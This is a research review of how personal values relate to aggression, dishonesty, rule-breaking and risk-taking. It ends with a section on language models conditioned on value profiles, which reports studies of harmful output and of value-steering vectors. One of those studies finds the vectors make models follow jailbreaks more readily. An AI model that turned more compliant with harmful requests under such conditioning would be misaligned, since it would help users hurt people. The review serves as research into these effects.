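For violence among the young adults in Duisburg, r₁ was .11 and r₂ was .30. Hedonism's remaining link to violence is therefore zero if the correlation between the two values, c, is about .37, a plausible figure for neighbouring values, and negative if c is higher. In the pooled samples on approval of dishonesty, the average r₁ was .13 and the average r₂ was .16. With the same c of .37, hedonism's β is still about .08.

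Hedonism thus probably has no link of its own with violence, but it may have a small one with tolerance of cheating. This is plausible because few people enjoy hitting someone, but dodging a fare saves money they can spend on pleasure. The German surveys in which hedonism was among the best predictors of delinquency fit this explanation, because much delinquency is petty. A proper test would put hedonism and stimulation in one regression and use an outcome that harms other people, such as drunk driving.

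### When only the person choosing is at risk

Someone who skydives with a licensed school deceives nobody, breaks no rule and knows the danger. Most people would call this a free choice, and it seems wrong to group it with drunk driving. Grouping them would also make people who value stimulation look like a threat to others, when many of them mainly endanger themselves. Weinstein and colleagues' general score has this problem because it combines skydiving with leaving young children alone at home.

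But few risks affect only the person who takes them. Unprotected sex can infect a partner, a shared password can expose an employer's files, and a climber's fall can endanger the rescue team. Rudnev and Vauclair's review cites a study of American students in which Dollinger and Kobayashi combined binge drinking and drunk driving into one measure. Students who valued stimulation, hedonism, self-direction or power scored higher on it, but the combined score doesn't show which values were associated with drunk driving, which endangers other road users.

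Consent also requires understanding the risk. A ten-year-old who drinks alcohol has not accepted the risk the way an adult skydiver has, and neither has someone who installs a virus thinking it is security software. There are good reasons to prevent such harm even if nobody else suffers.

Risk-taking of this kind counts as unsafe behaviour because the definition at the start includes endangering oneself. It needs a separate score, however, because different values predict it. Stimulation and security best predict whether someone will try skydiving, while power better predicts whether a driver will ignore the speed limit.

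## What it means to say that a value predicts behaviour

Psychologists say that a value "predicts" a behaviour when people who score higher on the value show more of the behaviour, or less of it. They often measure both on the same day, so "predicts" doesn't necessarily mean that they forecast the behaviour. Suppose teenagers who value power get into more fights. Wanting power might lead them to fight, winning fights might teach them to enjoy power, or an older brother might have encouraged both. The correlation could be the same in all three cases. Even if wanting power causes fights, most teenagers who want it may never hit anyone, so a questionnaire about values could fail to identify the ones who will.

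Saying that a value predicts a behaviour can mean that the two are correlated, that the value causes the behaviour, or that we can use people's values to identify who will behave that way. There is good evidence that several values are correlated with harmful conduct, but much weaker evidence that they cause it. For rare acts such as violence, correlations of the usual size are far too low to identify the people who will commit them.

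### Self-reports and the wish to look good

Most studies take both the values and the behaviour from the same person's answers. If some people try harder than others to look good, this alone can produce a correlation. Suppose that the wish to look good correlates at −.30 with admitting to aggression and at −.30 with admitting to a desire for power. The two admissions would then correlate at

(−.30) × (−.30) = .09

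even if power had nothing to do with aggression. The same wish would presumably lead people to claim more benevolence and more respect for rules, and so make those values look protective. This is the pattern that the value theory predicts, which makes it less convincing when it turns up in self-reports. Centring doesn't solve the problem, because it corrects for a habit of rating everything highly, not for a habit of rating virtues highly.

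In a study of immigrant adolescents in Israel by Ohana and colleagues, the correlation between values and aggression varied with who reported the aggression. Across four surveys, adolescents' self-enhancement correlated at .36 to .39 with the aggression they reported themselves, but at only .03 to .25 with the aggression their parents reported. Part of this gap may arise because the adolescents reported both their values and their aggression. But parents and adolescents also answered different questions about aggression, and their reports hardly agreed, correlating at .02, .09, .27 and .13 in the four surveys. Parents miss much of what happens at school, so the low correlations with their reports don't prove that the higher ones are wrong.

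Classmates see more of a student's aggression, and Benish-Weisman and McDonald found that values still correlate with aggression when classmates report it. Students' wish to look good can't explain that result.

### Values first or aggression first

If self-enhancement values cause aggression, adolescents who hold them should become more aggressive over time than adolescents who start out equally aggressive but do not hold them. Ohana and colleagues tested this in 180 families who had moved to Israel from Russia, Ukraine or Belarus within the previous five years. The adolescents, aged 11 to 17 at the start, completed online questionnaires four times at six-month intervals between 2020 and 2022. A parent, usually the mother, also reported on the adolescent's aggression.

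The researchers estimated how much values and aggression changed from one survey to the next. They then tested whether the earlier level of each predicted later change in the other, after accounting for the other's earlier level. No group of values predicted later change in aggression, but aggression predicted later change in values.

| Group of values | Later change with more self-reported aggression (β) | Later change with more parent-reported aggression (β) |
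|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | .34 to .47 | .25 to .30 |
| Openness to change | .23 to .33 | Not significant |
| Self-transcendence | −.31 to −.38 | Not significant |
| Conservation | −.23 to −.27 (p < .10 only) | Not significant |

Ohana and colleagues explain this with two ideas from social psychology. According to self-perception theory, people work out what they value partly by observing what they do. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when they act against their values, and they can reduce it by changing those values. A boy who has bullied others may conclude that he likes being in charge, or decide that kindness matters less than he had thought. The researchers suggest that behaviour is especially likely to shape values after migration, when some adolescents use aggression to cope with rejection or to gain status in a new school.

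The study is too small to settle the question. Only 125 families took part in the fourth survey, and by then up to 46% of the answers on some measures were missing. Those who dropped out did not differ noticeably from those who stayed, so the missing data may not have biased the results, but it did make them less precise. A small sample can also easily miss a real effect of values on aggression, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. In the parents' reports, adolescents hardly differed in how their aggression changed, so there was almost no variation for values to predict.

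The adolescents rated themselves on a scale of social aggression, with items about excluding people and trying to hurt their feelings, so even if the result is right, it may not apply to violence.

The published correlations allow a simpler check, in which the two scores from one survey together predict each score in the next. In the first six months, the link from aggression to later self-enhancement is

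β = (.36 − .37 × .68) / (1 − .37²) ≈ .13

Here .36 is the correlation between aggression and self-enhancement six months later, .37 is the correlation between the two at the start, and .68 is the correlation between the two self-enhancement scores. Over the three intervals, aggression predicts later self-enhancement at .13, .17 and .06 (average .12), while self-enhancement predicts later aggression at .06, .01 and .14 (average .07). With about 150 adolescents or fewer in each interval, chance could easily produce a difference that small. These figures are not on the same scale as the published ones, which describe change, but they suggest that the one-way effect depends partly on the statistical model.

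Earlier studies that followed young people over time did find effects of values on behaviour. In *The interplay between values and aggression in adolescence*, Benish-Weisman surveyed 678 Israeli pupils once a year from grade 8 to grade 10 and measured aggression by classmates' nominations. Pupils who valued self-enhancement more were more aggressive a year later, but aggression did not significantly predict later self-enhancement, which is the opposite of what Ohana and colleagues found. In Benish-Weisman's study, self-transcendence and aggression each predicted the other.

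Aquilar, Bacchini and Affuso (2018), in *Three-year cross-lagged relationships among adolescents' antisocial behavior*, surveyed 407 Italian ninth-graders three times, a year apart. Pupils who placed more value on self-transcendence or conservation later reported less antisocial behaviour, while self-enhancement and openness to change had no effect. Pupils' judgments of how wrong it is to break moral and social rules explained part of the protective effect. This strengthens the case that values influence behaviour through attitudes, since the Duisburg violence study measured values only once.

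Vecchione, Döring and colleagues (2015), in *Reciprocal relations across time between basic values and value-expressive behaviors*, questioned 310 Italian sixth-graders three times over six months about their values and 16 everyday behaviours that express the four groups of values. A model in which values and behaviour affected each other fitted the answers better than models with an effect in only one direction or in neither. Values affected behaviour slightly more strongly than behaviour affected values. But behaviour was less stable than values, which left more change for values to predict. The study did not measure violence or cheating.

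The children reported both their values and their behaviour. Vecchione and colleagues argue that relying on self-reports is unlikely to create links between answers given three months apart. But wanting to look good is a lasting habit, so it could affect a child's answers in both December and March.

Ohana and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Benish-Weisman's to migration. They may be right, but the two studies also differ in who reported the aggression, how long the intervals were and how the researchers modelled change. Benish-Weisman's study had nearly four times as many participants and did not rely on pupils' reports of their own aggression, so it deserves more weight. Its results support an effect of self-enhancement on aggression, although Aquilar and colleagues found no such effect on antisocial behaviour. The evidence is more consistent for self-transcendence,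 which predicted less harmful conduct later in both studies.

Following people over time also can't rule out a cause that changes both values and behaviour, such as a new group of friends. Benish-Weisman, Oreg and Berson (2022), in *The Contribution of Peer Values to Children's Values and Behavior*, measured the values of 15,008 children in grades 3 to 9 and collected teachers' reports on the behaviour of 3,476 of them. When a child's peers gave a value more weight, that value tended to grow stronger in the child. For every group of values except self-transcendence, peers' values were linked to the child's behaviour through the child's own values. But friends can also influence behaviour directly. A boy whose new friends admire toughness might start fighting in autumn and rate power higher in spring, and a survey would make it look as if fighting had changed his values.

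### Experiments that shift values

Experimenters can rule out hidden causes by changing the values of a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing how the two halves behave. They can at least change the values. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 experiments, mostly with university students, and concluded that deliberate attempts to shift people's values can succeed. For example, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing yourself to care about others*, gave students exercises that emphasised the importance of helping, and American students then rated benevolence higher.

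A programme can change values other than the ones it targets. Russo, Döring and Barni (2024) tried to encourage concern for others among adolescents during the pandemic, but their programme raised conservation values, not universalism or benevolence. They suggest this happened because caring for others at the time meant following rules and keeping one's distance.

Some experimenters prime a value, which means bringing it to mind, instead of trying to change it. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, found that people primed with achievement did better at a puzzle and gave the experimenter less help, while people primed with benevolence did worse and helped more. This fits the value circle, where the two values are on opposite sides. But helping less is not the same as doing harm, and researchers have often failed to replicate other priming effects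 in social psychology.

Priming can also strengthen the link between people's existing values and their behaviour. PsyPost's *Homo economicus vs homo sociologicus* describes a study by Tao and Au in which people who valued achievement and power shared less money. Values influenced sharing more after participants tried to recall as many items as they could from Schwartz's questionnaire. This fits the idea that values affect behaviour mainly when people have them in mind.

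The closest experimental evidence on harmful conduct concerns lying for money. In *The Effects of Extrinsic Values on Unethical Decision Making and Behaviour*, Yam, Lu and colleagues (2025) exposed people to cues about extrinsic values, which centre on wealth, fame and appearance. In experiments with 170 people in Macao and 197 in Britain, those who received the cues were more likely to lie for money than those in control groups. Wealth is part of power in Schwartz's theory, so focusing on wealth may well cause dishonesty. But the cues probably affected what people were thinking about at the time more than what they consider important in life, and the results are not evidence about dominance, which is also part of power.

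Yam and colleagues also cite evidence about attitudes rather than acts. In a pooled analysis of 27 experimental studies, with 3,649 people in total, materialistic values made people more tolerant of greed, stealing and business corruption.

Pulfrey and Butera's speech experiment is a reason for caution. On average, students who read a speech praising equality and helping condoned cheating about as much as those who read one praising wealth and success. Only students who already valued self-enhancement highly condoned cheating less if they read the equality speech, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Pulfrey and Butera did not check whether the speech changed anyone's values, so it may only have reminded these students that cheating is unpopular.

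None of these experiments raised people's own power values and then counted assaults or thefts, and it would be unethical to try. Researchers could more easily try to strengthen benevolence instead, in randomly chosen school classes, then check that the pupils' values had changed and have outside observers record aggression over the next year.

### Values or personality

A personality trait could explain both a person's values and their conduct. The most likely candidates are narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation of other people) and psychopathy (a combination of low empathy, impulsiveness and little guilt), which psychologists together call the Dark Triad.

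In *Values and the Dark Side*, Petrov, Lim and colleagues (2026) pooled 34 studies of Schwartz's values and the Dark Triad traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). People higher in any of the three traits tended to give more weight to self-enhancement and openness to change, and less to self-transcendence and conservation. In *Dark Triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness-to-change values*, Hedrih (2026) reports that self-enhancement was most strongly linked to narcissism, while the other three value groups were most strongly linked to psychopathy. Psychopathy and Machiavellianism were also twice as strongly linked to low self-transcendence as narcissism was.

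Aggression and approval of dishonesty correlate with the four groups of values in the same directions. Values might therefore predict harmful conduct only because they reveal dark traits. The analysis by Petrov and colleagues can't test this, since it covers traits and values but not conduct. A test needs all three. Suppose that power correlates at .15 with some harmful act, that a dark trait correlates at .30 with the act, and that power and the trait correlate at .40 with each other. After adjusting for the trait, the link between power and the act almost disappears:

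β = (.15 − .40 × .30) / (1 − .40²) ≈ .04

Even such a result would not prove that the trait is the real cause, because traits partly summarise how people already behave, as Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi explain in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*. A person who often manipulates others will score high on Machiavellianism because of that behaviour. A measure that partly describes past misconduct has an unfair advantage over values in predicting future misconduct.

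Dark traits may also follow from bad behaviour. *Disengaging from Evil* (Sijtsema, Garofalo and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 502 Dutch adolescents once a year for three years. Antisocial behaviour predicted later increases in Machiavellianism, in a general measure of dark personality and in excuses for harmful acts, but none of these predicted later antisocial behaviour. The effects appeared only in boys. This is the same direction that Ohana and colleagues found for values, in a larger sample from a different country, though it too depends on self-reports.

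Values overlap less with personality traits. Parks-Leduc and colleagues pooled 60 studies of values and the "Big Five" traits (openness to experience, agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability). The links were consistent but generally not large, and weaker for traits that mainly concern emotion. Values can therefore provide information about conduct that the five traits do not. In a doctoral thesis with studies in Brazil and Spain, Nunes found that values explained antisocial and criminal behaviour better than the Big Five did.

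In the die-rolling game, by contrast, the trait of honesty-humility predicted cheating, and there was no clear sign that values did. The two results are compatible because honesty-humility is not one of the Big Five and is roughly the opposite of the dark traits. Values may predict harmful conduct better than broad personality traits do, but less well than a trait defined by how willing someone is to exploit others.

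Traits also probably don't simply produce values. *Ethics-Relevant Values as Antecedents of Personality Change* followed adults over time and measured self-interest and individualism rather than Schwartz's ten values. Where a trait seemed to predict later change in a value, the value also predicted later change in the trait. Adjusting for personality may therefore remove part of the effect of values as well as the separate effect of personality.

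### Picking out the violent few

A value can help predict violence without causing it, so someone might still hope to use values to identify people who will become violent. Suppose that 2% of people commit a violent act in a given year and that a value correlates at .30 with the underlying tendency to do so. Suppose also that the value and the tendency are both normally distributed, and that people become violent if their tendency is above a threshold. Suppose someone then flags the 10% of people who score highest on the value.

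If the tendency is measured in standard deviations from the average, 2% of people are above 2.05, so that is the threshold. People in the top tenth on the value are on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on it. Their average tendency to violence is therefore only

.30 × 1.755 ≈ 0.53

People with the same value score still differ widely in their tendency, with a standard deviation of

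√(1 − .30²) ≈ .95

For a typical flagged person, the threshold is therefore

(2.05 − 0.53) / .95 ≈ 1.60

standard deviations above what their value score would lead one to expect. About 5.5% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. Averaging over everyone in the top tenth, instead of using one typical score, gives 5.6%. In a population of 10,000, the results would be:

| | Violent | Not violent | Total |
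|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 144 | 8,856 | 9,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

About 94% of the flagged people would not be violent, and the flag would miss 72% of the people who would be. Yet people in the top tenth are almost three times as likely to be violent as the average person, and about fifteen times as likely as people in the bottom tenth. A headline reporting the fifteenfold difference would be accurate, but readers could easily conclude from it that most people in the top tenth are dangerous.

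Part of the problem is that the flagged group is five times as large as the violent one, so at least 800 of its 1,000 members must be non-violent. But a stricter cut-off would barely help, because even if only the top 2% were flagged, about 92% of them would still not be violent.

Values are more informative about common behaviour. If half of all people did something, such as telling a small lie for money, the same correlation of .30 would mean that about 71% of the top tenth did it. That group would clearly differ from the rest, but predicting that any one member did it would still be wrong nearly three times in ten.

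Real questionnaires would do worse than the violence example, because the .30 assumes that the value is measured without error. If the score has a reliability of .50, close to that of the short power scale, its correlation with the tendency falls to

.30 × √.50 ≈ .21

and the share of violent people in the top tenth falls to about 4.3%.

Researchers also cannot observe the tendency to be violent, only whether someone was violent. If 2% of people were violent, a correlation of .30 with the tendency becomes a correlation of only about .10 with the yes-or-no record. A correlation of .10 with a rare act can therefore reflect as strong a link as a correlation of .30 with a detailed attitude scale.

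Combining several values improves the prediction only slightly. In the Israeli high schools, values together correlated at about .35 with reported violence. If the same correlation held in this example, about 6.4% of the people with the highest combined scores would be violent, instead of 5.6%.

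## Which links hold across studies and cultures

A link between a value and a kind of behavior replicates if researchers using a different measure in a different country find the same sign and a similar size. The sign is easy to check, but the size is harder because corrected and uncorrected correlations are not comparable.

Studies can also disagree when the link is the same in every country. Suppose a value correlates at .15 with some behaviour everywhere, and researchers survey 200 people in each of three countries. Each survey has about a 56% chance of finding a significant link, so all three will find one only about 18% of the time. Someone who counted significant results would usually conclude, wrongly, that the link depends on culture.

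People who call values universal may mean that values form the same circle in every country, that people everywhere rank them alike, or that a given value is linked to the same behavior everywhere. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, people in one country might care far less about power on average than people in another, yet in both countries those who care most about power might get into the most fights.

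### The value circle in 104 countries

*Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018) reports correlations among the four groups of values in 376 samples from 104 countries, using data from three questionnaires. Opposite groups were negatively correlated in every sample. The correlations ranged from −.45 to −.86 between openness to change and conservation, and from −.26 to −.76 between self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

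Some of this is an arithmetic effect of centring. If four scores always add up to zero and vary equally, the six correlations among them average −.33, whatever people care about. When the researchers used uncentred scores, almost all the correlations turned positive, even those between opposites. But the order of the correlations, which is all the theory predicts, stayed much the same.

Openness to change correlated negatively with self-transcendence in nearly every sample, while its correlation with self-enhancement was positive on average. This is surprising because openness to change lies between the two on the circle and so looks equally compatible with both. In most countries, then, values divide mainly into those focused on oneself (self-enhancement and openness to change) and those focused on other people and the social order (self-transcendence and conservation).

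The circle also implies a second division, between growth (openness to change and self-transcendence) and self-protection (self-enhancement and conservation). This division is pronounced only in richer countries. National income per person explained up to 40% of the differences between samples in how the four groups of values correlated. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that people who worry about survival concentrate on self-protective goals, and that wealth lets a population pursue a wider range of goals. They doubt that poor measurement explains the pattern, because it appeared with all three questionnaires. However, after they adjusted for income, the first division was stronger and the second weaker in countries with more schooling, which they had not expected and could not fully explain.

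People also rank the values differently across countries. Rudnev and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt sorted Europeans into five groups by their value profiles. About 20% of Europeans gave high importance to both openness to change and self-transcendence. These people were more common in richer countries, and the researchers found none in some poorer ones.

A different ranking of values doesn't by itself change the link between a value and conduct, since a correlation within a country compares its residents only with one another. But it can make the link harder to detect. If nearly everyone in a country considers benevolence very important, their scores hardly differ, so those scores can't predict much about who behaves badly.

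### One value can stand in for another

How values correlate with one another affects how each correlates with conduct. Suppose that conservation restrains people from some offence in every country, with a β of −.25, and that self-transcendence has no effect of its own. Self-transcendence will still correlate with the offence at

r = −.25 × c

where c is the correlation between the two groups of values. Across the 376 samples, c ranged from −.45 to .55. Self-transcendence would therefore correlate with the offence at about −.14 in one sample and .11 in another. It would seem to protect people from offending in the first and to encourage offending in the second, although people in both places respond to their values in exactly the same way.

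Davidov and colleagues found in 2008 that self-transcendence was more closely linked to welcoming immigrants in richer countries than in poorer ones. Rudnev and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain this difference. In poorer countries, people who score high on self-transcendence also tend to score low on openness to change, which may make them warier of newcomers. Their low openness partly offsets the effect of self-transcendence, and the 2008 analysis did not adjust for openness.

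In many poorer countries, people who hold self-transcendence values also tend to hold conservation values. This also makes it harder to test whether self-transcendence restrains people from harming a victim while conservation restrains them from breaking a rule, because a simple correlation can't separate the two effects. Researchers could test this more easily in rich countries, where the two groups of values are more independent. Elsewhere, they would need larger samples and a regression that includes both groups.

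### Approval of antisocial acts in 78 countries

*Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, Euh and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest comparison of countries, covering 78 across two waves of the World Values Survey. Respondents rated whether acts such as cheating on taxes or a man beating his wife can be justified. The questions in the second wave also covered theft and violence against other people.

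The researchers combined power, achievement, hedonism and self-direction into a personal-focus score, and universalism, benevolence and conformity into a social-focus score. They also recruited 601 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 572 who passed enough attention checks. These participants completed a longer values questionnaire and reported their own aggression, harmful conduct at work (such as wasting an employer's supplies on purpose) and illicit acts such as theft and serious violence. Each figure in the table for one focus adjusts for the other.

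| Outcome | Where | Personal focus (β) | Social focus (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of antisocial acts, 2005–2009 | 51 countries | .13 | −.21 |
| Approval of antisocial acts, 2010–2014 | 60 countries | .08 | −.19 |
| Aggression | United States | .28 | −.57 |
| Harmful conduct at work | United States | .07 (not significant) | −.34 |
| Illicit acts | United States | .16 | −.20 |

Both links had the same direction in most countries. Social focus went with less approval of antisocial acts in 98% of countries in the first wave and in all 60 in the second. Personal focus went with more approval in 96% of countries in the first wave and 85% in the second, but the strength of this link varied considerably. If the second-wave results for individual countries follow a normal distribution, 80% of them should lie between about −.30 and −.08 for social focus, and between about −.05 and .22 for personal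 focus. The link with social focus is therefore several times stronger in some countries than in others, and the link with personal focus may be close to zero in quite a few.

Personal focus is a weak predictor, probably partly because it includes self-direction. Self-direction had no consistent link with approval of dishonesty in the samples that Feldman and colleagues pooled, so including it dilutes any link with power. Two other self-focused scales in the American survey support this explanation, because they had opposite links with aggression. People with a strong wish for influence and status reported more aggression (β = .49), while people who saw themselves as independent of others reported less (β = −.19).

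The agreement across 78 countries is also less impressive than it sounds. Feldman and colleagues found no sign that culture changes the links with dishonesty, but they too relied heavily on the World Values Survey, so the two analyses are not independent. The researchers also compared personal with social focus, the division among values that holds in almost every country. A comparison of growth with self-protection might well have shown larger differences between rich and poor countries. The outcome combines approval of tax fraud with approval of violence, so it cannot show whether a value matters more for one than for the other.

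The American results show how easily scoring can reverse a sign. Personal and social focus correlated at .63, because the scores were uncentred and some people rate everything highly. Without adjusting for social focus, the correlation between personal focus and aggression would be about

.28 + .63 × (−.57) ≈ −.08

Without centred scores, people who rated power, pleasure and independence highly would look slightly less aggressive than others, because most of them also rated kindness and conformity highly. Only those who cared more about themselves than about other people were more aggressive. Two studies of the same population could therefore report correlations with opposite signs if only one used centred scores.

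Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues also tested whether the pattern holds without asking about values. They used descriptions of personality instead, such as being independent or understanding, in data on 1,319 young American adults. Self-focused people reported slightly more theft, violence and similar acts in the past year (β = .12), and people focused on others reported less (β = −.19). These figures are close to those for approval in the World Values Survey, although both the measure and the outcome differed.

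The meta-analysis in *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* found that the motives behind prosocial and antisocial behaviour are partly shared and partly distinct. Likewise, in the second wave of the World Values Survey, people with a stronger personal focus were more likely both to approve of antisocial acts and to have supported a charity or an environmental cause. Donating can improve a person's reputation, so self-interested people have a reason to donate. Someone who values power may therefore be generous in public and also prone to cheat.

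Another reason to doubt self-reports is that people in some countries may try harder than people in others to look good. In 2017 Schwartz and colleagues asked 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States to rate their own behaviour, and asked a partner of each to rate it too. Researchers could use the same design for aggression and cheating to check, in several countries at once, whether the links with values depend on who reports the behaviour.

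### Strict norms

Culture can also affect how far people act on their values. In *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?*, Boer and Fischer (2013) pooled 91 samples from 31 countries and concluded that the setting people live in affects how closely their values are related to their attitudes. According to *Perceived significant others values*, Boer and Fischer tested ecological, economic and cultural influences. Attitudes about care and fairness were related mainly to the contrast between a focus on oneself and a focus on others. Violence and cheating are failures of care and fairness, so this contrast should also be related to them in most places, though not equally strongly in all.

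How strictly a society enforces its norms probably affects how well values predict behaviour. Psychologists call a culture tight if its norms are strong and people tolerate little deviance, and loose if its norms are weak. Elster and Gelfand (2021), in *When guiding principles do not guide*, compared 38,924 people in 24 nations. In loose cultures, people who valued self-transcendence did more for the environment and were more involved in civic life, and people who valued conservation were more religious in their behaviour. In tight cultures these links almost disappeared. Adjusting for national wealth or individualism did not change the result.

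This makes sense if strict norms leave people little choice. Where everyone is expected to attend religious services, devout and indifferent people both go, so their values don't predict whether they attend.

Later experiments support only half of that account. Elster and Ron (2025), in *The Moderating Effect of Cultural Tightness on the Influence of Personal Values*, prompted people with either personal values or social norms and measured their environmental intentions and behaviour. One study (762 people) measured how tight people's culture was, and another (564 people) manipulated it. In loose settings, only values had an effect. In tight settings, both values and norms had an effect, although the researchers had expected norms to take over from values. These effects were on stated intentions, and neither study found a matching change in overt behaviour.

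The two results are compatible. Reminding people of a value during an experiment makes it unusually easy to act on, whereas the survey recorded what people did in ordinary life, when norms may be more prominent than values. It is also possible that tight norms prevent people from acting on their intentions without changing those intentions.

Neither project measured aggression, cheating or crime. Even loose cultures have strong norms against assault and burglary, backed by police and courts, so tightness may make little difference to how well values predict serious crime. It could matter more for fare-dodging or drinking, which some societies tolerate and others condemn. In the second wave of the World Values Survey, people with more socially focused values disapproved more of antisocial acts in all 60 countries, some of which almost certainly have strict norms. Strict norms therefore don't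 seem to erase the link between values and opinions, though they might still weaken the link between values and behaviour.

### Ten values and four kinds of conduct

The table shows the direction of each link, the number of countries it is based on, and the kind of measure. S means people reported their own acts, O means classmates reported them, and A means people gave opinions or stated intentions. "Mixed" means results differ between studies, either on the direction of the link or on whether there is one. An asterisk means the researchers merged the value with a neighbouring one. A plus sign means further countries contributed data.

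| Value | Aggression | Dishonesty | Rule-breaking | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Positive, 4, S/O | Positive, 40+, A | Positive, 14*, S | Mixed, 3+, S/A |
| Achievement | Absent, 1, S | Positive, 40+, A | Positive, 14*, S | Mixed, 2+, S/A |
| Hedonism | Absent, 1, S | Positive, 40+, A | Positive, 1, S/A | Positive, 21+, S/A |
| Stimulation | Positive, 1, S | Positive, 40+, A | Positive, 14, S | Positive, 2+, S/A |
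| Self-direction | Absent, 1, S | Absent, 40+, A | Unknown | Mixed, 21+, S/A |
| Universalism | Negative, 3, S | Negative, 40+, A | Negative, 14*, S | Mixed, 3+, S/A |
| Benevolence | Negative, 1, S | Negative, 40+, A | Negative, 14*, S | Mixed, 2+, S/A |
| Tradition | Negative, 1*, S | Negative, 40+, A | Negative, 1, S/A | Negative, 2+, S/A |
| Conformity | Negative, 3, S | Negative, 40+, A | Negative, 1, S/A | Negative, 3+, S/A |
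| Security | Negative, 1, S | Negative, 40+, A | Negative, 1, A | Negative, 3+, S/A |

The link between power and aggression is the best established because it holds across countries and kinds of measure. It appeared in pupils' self-reports in Israel and Italy and in attitudes to violence in Germany, and McDonald and colleagues found it in classmates' nominations in Israel and the United States. Universalism and conformity were linked to less aggression in Germany, Israel and Italy, though the evidence for each of these values on its own comes mainly from self-reports.

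Dishonesty has been studied in by far the most countries, but nearly all of that evidence is about what people approve of. The few studies that measured actual cheating took place in India, Hong Kong and Switzerland. They scored whole groups of values, so we cannot tell from them whether power or achievement was responsible. Their results also conflict, even between the two Swiss puzzle tests. The link between power and tolerance of dishonesty is therefore well supported, but a link between power and dishonest acts is only plausible.

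The main evidence linking rule-breaking to concern for others is the survey of white-collar crime in 14 countries. The evidence that tradition and conformity restrain rule-breaking comes mostly from German surveys, several of them by the same small group of researchers, and the effect was less consistent in the 14 countries. The positive entry for achievement is weak evidence, because the 14-country survey combined achievement with power.

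Several entries about aggression depend on the study of young adults in Duisburg, fewer than 50 of whom were violent. These include the findings that aggression is linked to stimulation but not to achievement. The stimulation result has some support from Israel, where pupils who valued openness to change were named as more aggressive by their classmates. The achievement result should be tested in a second country, because the claim that aggression is linked to dominance but not to ambition depends heavily on it.

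Risk-taking has the most mixed entries, many of them because the studies measured different kinds of risk. For example, power was linked to traffic violations in Latvia but not to general risk-taking in Israel. Security, conformity and tradition were linked to caution about many kinds of risk, so their negative entries are more dependable than most of the positive ones.

Most studies that measured harmful conduct come from Europe or Israel. Sub-Saharan Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Middle East outside Israel appear mainly in opinion surveys, and Latin America contributes only a few studies of adolescents. Many countries in these regions are poorer than those where the evidence comes from, and self-transcendence and conservation are hardest to tell apart in poorer countries. A finding from Germany that universalism restrains violence might hold in Nigeria or Bangladesh, but people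 there who value universalism may also differ from their neighbours in how much they value conformity, so either value could be what restrains them.

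## Do language models given a value profile show the same links?

A value-conditioned model is a language model prompted or trained to answer in line with a given value profile. If people who value power are more aggressive, a model that answers as such a person might also write more abuse or give more help to a user who wants to hurt someone.

Language models given a value profile may show the same links because they learn from human writing, which often portrays tycoons as ruthless and nurses as kind. A model imitating someone who values power may also imitate how writers expect such a person to behave. But the links may differ, because stereotypes can exaggerate a real link or get it wrong. A model also gains nothing from winning a fight, so it lacks the motives that explain the links in people.

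In 2024, Yao and colleagues published Value FULCRA, a dataset that relates the text models produce to Schwartz's values, and linked harmful output to particular values. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*. They trained 154 versions of one model on different value profiles and compared their answers in 25 harm categories, such as hate speech and deception, to see which kinds of harm became more common with each profile.

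### Prompts, training and changes inside the model

The simplest way to give a model a value profile is to describe the person in the prompt. Choi and colleagues did this for comparison, using a prompt that defines the ten values, gives the person's score on each from 1 to 6, and asks the model to become this person.

How closely a model's answers resemble people's depends on the prompt. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models a questionnaire on the 19 narrower values, 300 times with each of five prompts. With the standard instructions, the models' answers did not show the correlations between values found in people. They came much closer when the prompt told the model to answer as someone with a particular priority, such as obeying all rules and laws.

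Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Choi and colleagues used a two-stage method by Kang and colleagues (2023). The model first learns to write arguments that fit the profile, then to state how far it agrees with statements about values. Other researchers train on survey ratings, or on pairs of answers where only one expresses the value. For pairs, they often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.

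Researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected answers to 26,334 questions that users had put to chatbots and sorted them by whether they expressed a given value. They then subtracted one average from another:

value vector = average activation for answers that express the value − average activation for answers that do not

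Adding this vector while the model writes makes its answers express the value more strongly.

Han and colleagues computed one set of vectors from answers to prompts that named a value and another from answers to prompts that did not. The two sets overlapped, but the part found only with value prompts made models follow instructions more closely in general, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A model told to value power might help with more harmful requests because it follows instructions more closely, not because valuing power is linked to harm.

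*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) compared the methods on 152 profiles from an American survey. The main model, Llama-3.1 8B, answered requests for advice in which two values conflict. The match in the table is a rank correlation between how much the user cares about the relevant values and how strongly another language model judged the answer to express them.

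| Conditioning method | Match with the user's profile | Quality of reasoning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | .13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | .13 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | .29 | 3.64 |
| Two most relevant values in the prompt | .37 | 3.81 |
| Two values in the prompt, plus changed activations | .48 | 3.16 |
| Two values in the prompt, plus fine-tuning | .52 | 3.41 |

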